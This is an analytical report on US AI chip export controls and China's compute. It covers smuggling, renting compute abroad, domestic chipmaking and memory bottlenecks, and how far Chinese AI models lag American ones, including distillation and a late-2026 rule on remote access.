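| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |

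On these figures, smugglers brought in about as much compute as legal sellers and half as much as Chinese chipmakers produced. If Epoch AI's higher estimate is right, smuggled compute was well above legal sales, almost three quarters of domestic production, and about a third of the compute physically in China. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

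The table understates legal sales for some purposes. It compares chips by calculating speed, so it counts the 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but according to ChinaTalk an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running models. The figures for Chinese chips depend on their makers' advertised performance.

Smuggling on this scale is possible because the world market is so large. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, which matches what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Soviet agents had no comparable opportunity with Western supercomputers. But vendors described orders of 200 or 300 chips to reporters in 2024, and chips scattered among many buyers are more useful for running models than for training the largest ones. The alleged Super Micro and Megaspeed operations matter more than their share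 of the total suggests, because they were large enough to supply whole clusters.

### The first weeks after the November rule

Suppliers reacted to the remote-access rule almost at once. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that servers already on order could not be shipped. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related data centres. Chinese companies had anticipated the change. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that, days before the rule appeared, Reuters sources said some had contacted data centre operators about reserving capacity.

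Chips already installed abroad are a harder problem. Data centres that served Chinese customers above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Some operators are reportedly trying to sell their chips instead. Buyers in China have paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for smuggled servers, so some of these chips could end up there, although moving them without a licence would be illegal. Something similar seems to have happened when Washington restricted the H20 in 2025. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July that year.

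## How fast is China replacing the chips and machines it cannot buy?

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese chipmakers supplied about a third of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, and that smuggled and rented foreign chips supplied about half. If Washington stops the smuggling and renting, Chinese AI developers will have to rely mostly on Chinese chips. The number of chips China can make depends on machines and parts from a few foreign companies, whose governments no longer let them sell China the best ones.

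### From bare silicon to an AI chip

A chipmaker starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine shines a pattern of light onto it to print the circuit outlines. Other machines then etch away material, deposit new layers and check for faults, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Finer lines let a chip do more calculations with the same electricity. The industry labels each generation in nanometres, such as 7 or 5, although the labels no longer match any real measurement.

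The more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these are immersion machines, which print more sharply because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in a single pass. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

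Firms such as Nvidia and Huawei design AI processors and pay a factory called a foundry to make them. The leading foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, and China's largest is SMIC. The finished processor sits beside stacked memory (also called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM), in which several memory chips lie on top of one another, joined by thousands of vertical connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the American controls from 2022 to 2024, explains that stacked memory delivers data about 130 times as fast as ordinary memory. AI developers need stacked memory as well as processors because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data.

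| Link in the chain | Main foreign suppliers | Who cut off the advanced kinds, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | The Netherlands, 2019 |
| Foundry work for Huawei | TSMC | United States, 2020 |
| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | American firms; Tokyo Electron of Japan | United States, October 2022; Japan, July 2023 |
| Immersion lithography | ASML; Nikon of Japan | Japan, July 2023; the Netherlands, September 2023 |
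| Stacked memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea; Micron of the United States | United States, December 2024 |

SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one to China. The American rules of October 2022 went much further. According to CSIS, they blocked AI chips, the software and machines for making them, and the components Chinese firms would need to build those machines themselves.

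### Eleven months to stock up

The American rules took effect nine months before Japan's and almost eleven months before the Dutch ones. During that time, American toolmakers lost Chinese sales that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML attributed much of the increase to a backlog of older orders, but Chinese chipmakers also had a reason to take delivery before the Dutch restrictions blocked it. Some licences let ASML keep shipping restricted models until the end of 2023.

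A few extra months of lithography machine sales can matter for many years. Chipmaking depends on these machines, and an immersion model can expose more than 200 wafers an hour and last for decades. The Dutch rule also left out an older immersion model that chipmakers can use to make 7-nanometre chips.

Chinese firms had other ways to get equipment. CSIS notes that an American company could legally supply an advanced Chinese factory from a plant outside the United States, as long as no Americans took part in the sale or servicing. SMIC had linked an advanced factory to one for older chips with an enclosed bridge that carried wafers between them, so the two worked as a single factory although the rules treated them differently. In December 2024 Washington extended its re-export controls to equipment from any plant that used even one American chip, and told suppliers to check for such bridges.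 It also added 140 companies to the Entity List.

Old machines still need spare parts and service. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the second Trump administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining their companies' machines in Chinese factories. Norway had similarly cut off support for the Soviet propeller machines. Such a ban could slowly wear down China's stockpile, but Chinese technicians have had years to learn to maintain the machines.

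### SMIC's chips and Huawei's output

SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips on its DUV machines by multi-patterning, which splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. TSMC made its own early 7-nanometre chips this way. Multi-patterning takes more machine time than a single EUV exposure, and each extra step could misalign the pattern and ruin the chip.

A Chinese company was selling a simple Bitcoin-mining chip made with SMIC's 7-nanometre process in 2021, before Washington restricted China's chip industry as a whole. In 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone showed that SMIC could make a complex 7-nanometre processor in volume. The German think tank MERICS put SMIC roughly five years behind TSMC, which introduced its 7-nanometre process in 2018. By December 2025, TechInsights' *2026 Market Outlook Reports* had confirmed that SMIC had made a newer Huawei phone chip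 with its next process, N+3, which the industry usually classes as 5-nanometre. TSMC began producing 5-nanometre chips in volume in 2020.

Judging by these dates, SMIC stayed about five years behind, just as Soviet copies of IBM computers stayed seven to eight years behind the originals. But N+3 packs circuits less tightly than TSMC's 5-nanometre process, so the real lag has probably grown. In *Escape Velocity*, the American analyst firm Futurum considers SMIC limited to 7-nanometre and early 5-nanometre chips without EUV machines.

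SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, so this is harder to establish. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield for Huawei's AI processors at about 40 percent, double that of a year earlier. A low yield raises the cost of each chip, but a government that wants the chips can cover the extra cost.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In June 2025 a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private estimates were several times higher. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, reports that Huawei will make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and that together they will have less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors will produce.

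The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached a similar estimate. It estimated Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors, against 6.89 million for the United States. Feith cited the estimate in testimony to Congress in June 2026 and put Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of the American total. Feith also said that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

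The longer trend looks better for China. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, a translation blog, passes on figures that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took from Epoch AI. They count all the AI chips that selected American and Chinese firms have ever supplied, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Date | American designers | Chinese designers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 2.5 million | 45,000 | 56 to 1 |
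| End of 2024 | 6.7 million | 185,000 | 36 to 1 |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 750,000 | 27 to 1 |

The Chinese total grew almost 17-fold and the American total eightfold, but the American lead widened from about 2.5 million to more than 19 million.

These figures overstate how well China has replaced foreign supplies, because they sort chips by the designer's nationality, not by where the chips were made. TSMC made more than two million processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon) for Huawei through another Chinese firm before the connection came to light in late 2024. Around the same time, CSIS wrote that Huawei's best AI processors still depended on Samsung's stacked memory. Losing both sources may explain why Huawei's 2026 output looks so small compared with the earlier growth. If Huawei's share of this year's chips is only 1 to 2 percent, the ratio of 27 to 1 may have stopped falling,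 unless other Chinese designers have made up the difference.

### Why memory is now the bottleneck

*The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), a RealClearMarkets opinion article, argues that the controls have already failed. It says SMIC was on course to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by 2025 and 80,000 by 2027, enough for "millions of accelerators a year, built without Western fabs or IP". But the machines in SMIC's factories are largely Dutch, Japanese and American.

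SMIC's wafer capacity also does not seem to be what limits Huawei's output of AI chips. A wafer fits roughly 80 dies of the size Huawei has used for its AI processors. At a 40 percent yield and two dies per chip, one wafer gives 16 chips. Huawei's 750,000 chips would then take about 47,000 wafers, or roughly one month of SMIC's supposed capacity. Phone processors use many of the wafers, and the capacity figure may be too high, but even a third of it would be enough for several times as many AI chips as Huawei makes.

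Futurum concluded in July 2026 that stacked memory was the limiting factor. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, needs eight stacks. Chinese firms bought large quantities from Samsung before the December 2024 ban, but they use up that stockpile as they build chips, whereas lithography machines can be reused.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November 2026 that no Chinese maker was producing stacked memory in volume. RealClearMarkets had predicted in October 2025 that a stockpile of older Japanese equipment at CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, would let China make its own stacks in time for the next Ascend generation, which went on sale in early 2026. Huawei was shipping its own stacked memory without saying who made it, so some Chinese firm may be further along than it admits.

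Huawei still can't meet demand for its AI chips. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei presented its coming Ascend 960DT to possible customers in early December and asked them to find their own stacked memory. The American ban applies to those customers too, so Huawei was in effect asking them to use old stock, smuggled stacks or whatever Chinese factories could spare. Three months earlier, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei had moved up the release of its next training chip by nine months but conceded that supply could not keep up with demand.

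Huawei's researchers plan to present a new memory design in February 2027 with a connection 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of the latest international standard. A wider connection moves more data at once, which could partly make up for slower memory chips. The design bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them up, so a factory cannot discard faulty chips before stacking them. If 90 percent of the chips on each wafer worked, only about 59 percent of the five-layer stacks would. The design is promising for a company that cannot buy the best memory, but it is not yet a source of supply. Futurum expects China to be able to make stacks that meet the latest international standard in 2028.

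### Building the machines at home

Chinese toolmakers have done best with machines for etching and for depositing layers, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In lithography, James reports, they aim to build five immersion machines a year, while ASML makes 130.

Even five machines a year surprised some analysts. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to have immersion lithography on a commercial scale around the mid-2030s. A month later a state-backed company in Shanghai was reported to be producing the machines, with the first due in 2026 at the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day. The forecast was about commercial scale, though, and at five machines a year China would need 26 years to build as many as ASML makes in one. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026)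 still treats the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) more modestly describes it as a move towards limited commercial use.

EUV is much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of the light source, one of the hardest parts of the machine, and claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, gives its power as 15 watts and says it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines use several hundred watts, and weaker light makes each exposure take longer. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, a vacuum chamber and a stage that holds the wafer steady to within a fraction of a nanometre. China also has a prototype of a whole EUV machine,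 but James reports that it had not made any chips by August 2026.

Specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. One, the EUV researcher Ahn Jin-ho, thought the announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions were pointless. The specialists are South Korean and may be biased, since South Korea's chipmakers compete with China's, but the low power of the light source supports their caution. By the time a Chinese machine works, ASML will probably have improved its own. Still, the news about immersion machines shows that forecasts of Chinese toolmaking can be too pessimistic, and the policy journal *American Affairs* counts about thirty Chinese organisations working on advanced lithography.

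### Did the controls speed China up?

Many critics say the controls backfire. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that tighter rules only push China towards self-reliance and end its dependence on American chips. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) cites a report that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. China Daily, a state newspaper, says the controls "catalyze" China's drive for self-sufficiency.

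Denial can speed up this replacement by giving local suppliers customers. A chipmaker that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk its production line on an untested Chinese one. Once it fears losing foreign supply, it will help a local toolmaker fix the faults in its machines. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes this happening, and adds that the government has reportedly told firms to buy Chinese equipment even when it is less advanced.

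But self-reliance was Chinese policy long before 2018. USCC's chapter *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) traces such efforts back to Mao Zedong. Shanghai's main lithography company dates from 2002. The government set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan aimed to meet 40 percent of the country's needs for basic components by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. China missed the chip targets by a wide margin. American Affairs reports that Huawei now aims for 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028.

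The controls seem to have increased China's effort to replace foreign chips and machines. The national chip fund raised 204 billion yuan in its second round in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. Huawei, the most heavily restricted company, spent about 102 billion yuan on research in 2018 and about 180 billion in 2024, although its revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) concludes that China has accelerated "longstanding efforts" since 2019. The goal of making the whole AI system at home, from chips to software to models, is newer. MERICS noted in July 2025 that official documents had until recently called for international cooperation on AI.

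Higher spending does not prove that China is further ahead. Much of Huawei's research money has gone into recreating things it used to buy, such as chip-design tools and a phone operating system. One firm cited in the China Daily article developed some of China's first photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) for ArF lithography, but sold only a little over 10 million yuan of it (about $1.4 million) in 2024.

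The controls may have brought forward the date when China can make its own AI chips, but they have almost certainly delayed the date when it has as much compute as it would have had without them. Any speedup is likeliest in etching and deposition, where Chinese firms already had a base to build on. There is much less sign of one in EUV, where China has a 15-watt light source seven years after the Dutch refusal. Without controls, Chinese firms could have bought as many of Nvidia's best chips as they could afford, and SMIC would probably have had EUV machines since 2019. Being refused a supercomputer similarly gave India an industry sooner but a fast computer later.

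According to *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, the commission's annual report of November 2026 found that China had not overcome its bottlenecks in processor manufacturing, memory or equipment, and that the controls were the main reason. The commission has long favoured a hard line on China, but two of those bottlenecks, memory and equipment, are at links where China had to replace foreign suppliers it could no longer use freely, and the third, processor manufacturing, depends on the equipment.

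Selling China more chips now would probably not reverse its drive for self-sufficiency. Oxford Economics expects exports of Nvidia's H200 to have little effect on that drive, and Beijing restricted imports of the H20 soon after Washington had allowed them again. Huang's argument might have been right in 2018, but by 2026 Chinese leaders had seen the supply cut off several times and had little reason to trust it. In AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), experts say the latest curbs limit access to chips in the short term and strengthen the incentive to build them at home, while Washington considers further limits on equipment and memory.

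### Two policies and two production curves

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in December 2026 how different American policies would affect the compute gap, which it defines as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the gap in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. After that, it would depend mainly on how fast China could expand its own production. If Washington instead made deals with Beijing and let Chinese firms rent American compute through the large American cloud companies, the gap would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027.

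| Gap in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Renting through American cloud firms | 5 times | 3 times |

A doubling by 2027 is consistent with separate figures. Cowhig reports that in October 2026, before the new remote-access rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms to have the equivalent of 8.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, including 3 million made in China. If the firms lost all their rented chips and could not import more after 2026, legally or by smuggling, they would have about 4.9 million, which would make the gap about 1.8 times as large. Part of this is already happening. 吳 reports that Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in November.

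In both columns, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap in 2030, but its effect is much smaller if Chinese production grows quickly. Rhodium treats policy and production as separate, whereas the backfire argument is that strict enforcement speeds up production. The table allows a rough test of the extreme case, where strict rules guarantee fast growth and looser ones slow growth. The 2030 gap would then be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead in the meantime. After 2030, however, China would have a stronger chip industry if it had faced strict rules, and further denial would have less effect on it.

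Rhodium expects a muddled mix of the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. It expects Beijing to keep moving towards self-reliance in the meantime.

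## How far have chip controls set back Chinese AI models?

During 2026, most careful estimates put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones, although American companies had many times more compute. Chip controls probably caused only part of that lag. They seem to have had a larger effect on how many users Chinese companies can serve. Since November 2026, several companies have warned of longer delays.

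### Counting the months

Evaluators usually measure the gap by taking a new Chinese model's score and finding how long ago an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model released in June matches a score first reached by an American model the previous December, the gap is six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time a follower will need to match the leader's best current model. The forward-looking gap is closer to what policymakers mean by lead time, but it has to be forecast.

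No single test covers everything a model can do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), therefore combines many tests with a method that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the capabilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, then compares models by θ. In April 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

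DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before it saw any results, and the list included some that DeepSeek had not reported. The size of the gap varied greatly from one test to another:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
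| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |

Both models answered nearly all the mathematics questions correctly, so a developer that reported mainly mathematics scores would have appeared level with the leader. Percentage comparisons can mislead for the same reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 percent. In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Neither percentage can be converted into months, because three points can be a few weeks' progress on one test and a year's on another.

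Public tests can also overstate a model's ability. Their questions and answers circulate online and can end up in its training data, so the model may remember answers it could not have worked out. Z.ai, a Beijing company, placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that no developer could have trained on. American developers can train on public tests too, so this bias makes the gap look smaller only if Chinese developers do it more.

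Comparing only released models also makes the gap between American and Chinese models look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, and in April the company gave it only to selected partners. Chinese developers may also hold models back, but scaling01 argues that American companies were holding back more, partly because they were unsure what the law would let them release.

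### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI compares models with a method like CAISI's, in a series that begins in 2023. Every leading model in the series has been American. Through 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. They probably took longest to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

The Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had upset estimates putting Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. Kimi K3 beat the best public American models at building web pages. The analyst scaling01 put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on a popular index that gives heavy weight to everyday coding and office tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

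Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models at hacking. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test, the models had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire summarised the two institutes' verdict as a gap of close to six months.

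Other estimates from 2026 cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the strongest are Chinese. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the British institute's finding that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A September report by Mozilla, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the lag at four months.

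| Source | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average (4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, broad index | 4.4–5.3 |
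| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, everyday tasks | 1.2–1.6 |

The gap seems to have narrowed from about seven or eight months to between four and six. Forecasts put it higher. scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match Mythos Preview between December 2026 and March 2027, roughly nine to eleven months after Anthropic announced it. Even a short gap can matter because, by scaling01's account, the length of programming task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long.

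### What DeepSeek trained on

DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons through a problem before answering, in January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

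DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, the slowed-down Nvidia chips that Chinese firms could buy legally until October 2023. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips in all, some of them restricted.

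The reported cost of DeepSeek's V3, $5.6 million, covered only the final training run, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It left out experiments, failed runs, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the time that the comparable Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek saved much less than headlines about billions implied.

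Better methods produced much of the saving. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word it processes. DeepSeek's engineers did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which take less memory and time, and wrote special code to work around the H800's slow connections. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But methods were improving everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that V3 needed about a sixth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, which was 21 months older.

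DeepSeek's success reflects the loose rules of 2022 more than the tighter ones that followed, because chips bought before October 2023 kept working afterwards. Its later record looks more like a chip shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei chips, which delayed the release. V4 arrived in April 2026, 16 months after V3.

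### What share of the gap comes from chips?

The early gap between American and Chinese models owed little to the controls. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first rules, and for most of the following year Chinese firms could buy chips nearly equivalent to the restricted ones. The controls may still have slowed China in catching up with GPT-4. The gap later narrowed while the rules tightened, but that doesn't prove the controls had no effect, since smuggled and rented chips were making up for much of what Chinese firms could not buy.

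Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, which would explain why the capability gap has too.

Some of the compute gap is due to money rather than chip controls. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so it could not have matched Anthropic's spending even if Nvidia had been free to sell it anything. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could have bought far more chips than they did. If the average gap is seven months, and some of that is due to the American head start and to money, a reasonable guess is that controls delayed Chinese scores by a few months at most through 2025. The delay could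 have been close to zero for some models.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Chinese developers have also saved compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer opens accounts with an American company, sends many questions to the company's model, and collects the answers along with any reasoning the model shows. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers, which lets it skip much of the trial and error that the American company went through. It can also use the American model to grade the work of the model it is training. Strictly speaking, distillation uses the stronger model's internal probabilities, which outside customers seldom see, but the term is now used more loosely.

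A developer does not need much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. The results depend on the size of the student:

| Model | Parameters in use | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
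| Distilled copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Its effect is limited because a follower still has to do large-scale training to get strong reasoning, and because American companies can keep their best models private. Distillation helps a developer catch up with the frontier but not move ahead of it.

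Most of the evidence that Chinese firms distil American models comes from American companies and officials. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies in September, though analysts did not think distillation alone explained China's progress. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot of distillation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking supports the charge. That would make sense if safeguards make American models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave a distiller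 few good answers to copy.

These companies compete with the firms they accuse, and account records show what a firm collected but not how much its model improved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's conclusion in *On Kimi K3* seems about right. He finds that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's performance but explains nowhere near all of it, because the model's score is what the earlier Chinese trend and its unusual size would predict.

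The best evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai after American companies made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If that person is right, at least some of the delay came from American companies policing their accounts and would have happened without chip controls. The two restrictions still reinforce each other. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that wider distillation could undercut the chip curbs, and a developer with fewer chips has more reason to distil.

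### Matching a score is cheaper than serving millions

A developer trains a model once but needs compute for every answer it gives. A few thousand chips can therefore be enough to train a model that scores well on benchmarks, but not enough to offer it to many customers. DeepSeek had this problem in February 2025, when it stopped accepting new payments from software developers because it was short of servers.

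Efficient models get more use out of scarce chips. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven tests. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Open-weight releases also help, because foreign customers can run the model on their own hardware. Kimi K3 is less efficient, and scaling01 notes that it generally needs more computation than American models to reason through a problem.

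Chinese companies remain short of chips to serve users at home. DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to Benjamin Ho, a Maybank analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). China's lag in widespread use is probably longer than its lag in test scores, just as the Soviet lag in computers was several years longer for ordinary users than for the first copies. The shortage can also slow the next model, because companies need spare compute to run experiments.

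### The warnings of late 2026

The November rule on remote access threatens about a third of Chinese firms' compute. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress expected the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad to grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

Tencent told investors on 18 November that reduced access to compute could lengthen development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," its president, Martin Lau, said. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for building data centres, which would limit the growth of its cloud business. The Business Times' sources said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas compute entirely. Z.ai had hoped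 to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new rule could push it into early 2027 or later. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that it says matches models three to four times as large.

Only one of these delays, Z.ai's, had already happened, and it began before the rule. The others are forecasts. Executives may find American rules a convenient excuse for slow progress, but they also have reason not to alarm investors.

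If the interval between Moonshot's models doubled, as the company forecasts, and each model brought the same improvement as before, its pace would halve. After a year, it would be about six months further behind than otherwise. Added to Kimi K3's lag of about five months, that would put Moonshot about eleven months behind. The gap would be smaller if Moonshot used the extra time to make each model better. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which is plausible but would still be within the range of lags from 2023 to 2025.

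One reading is that the controls are finally working because Washington has closed the largest gap in them. Ho expects new model releases to slow significantly and the trouble to worsen over the coming months. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, since they may have to rent compute from larger Chinese rivals. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both, and its upper figure is well beyond any US lead since 2023.

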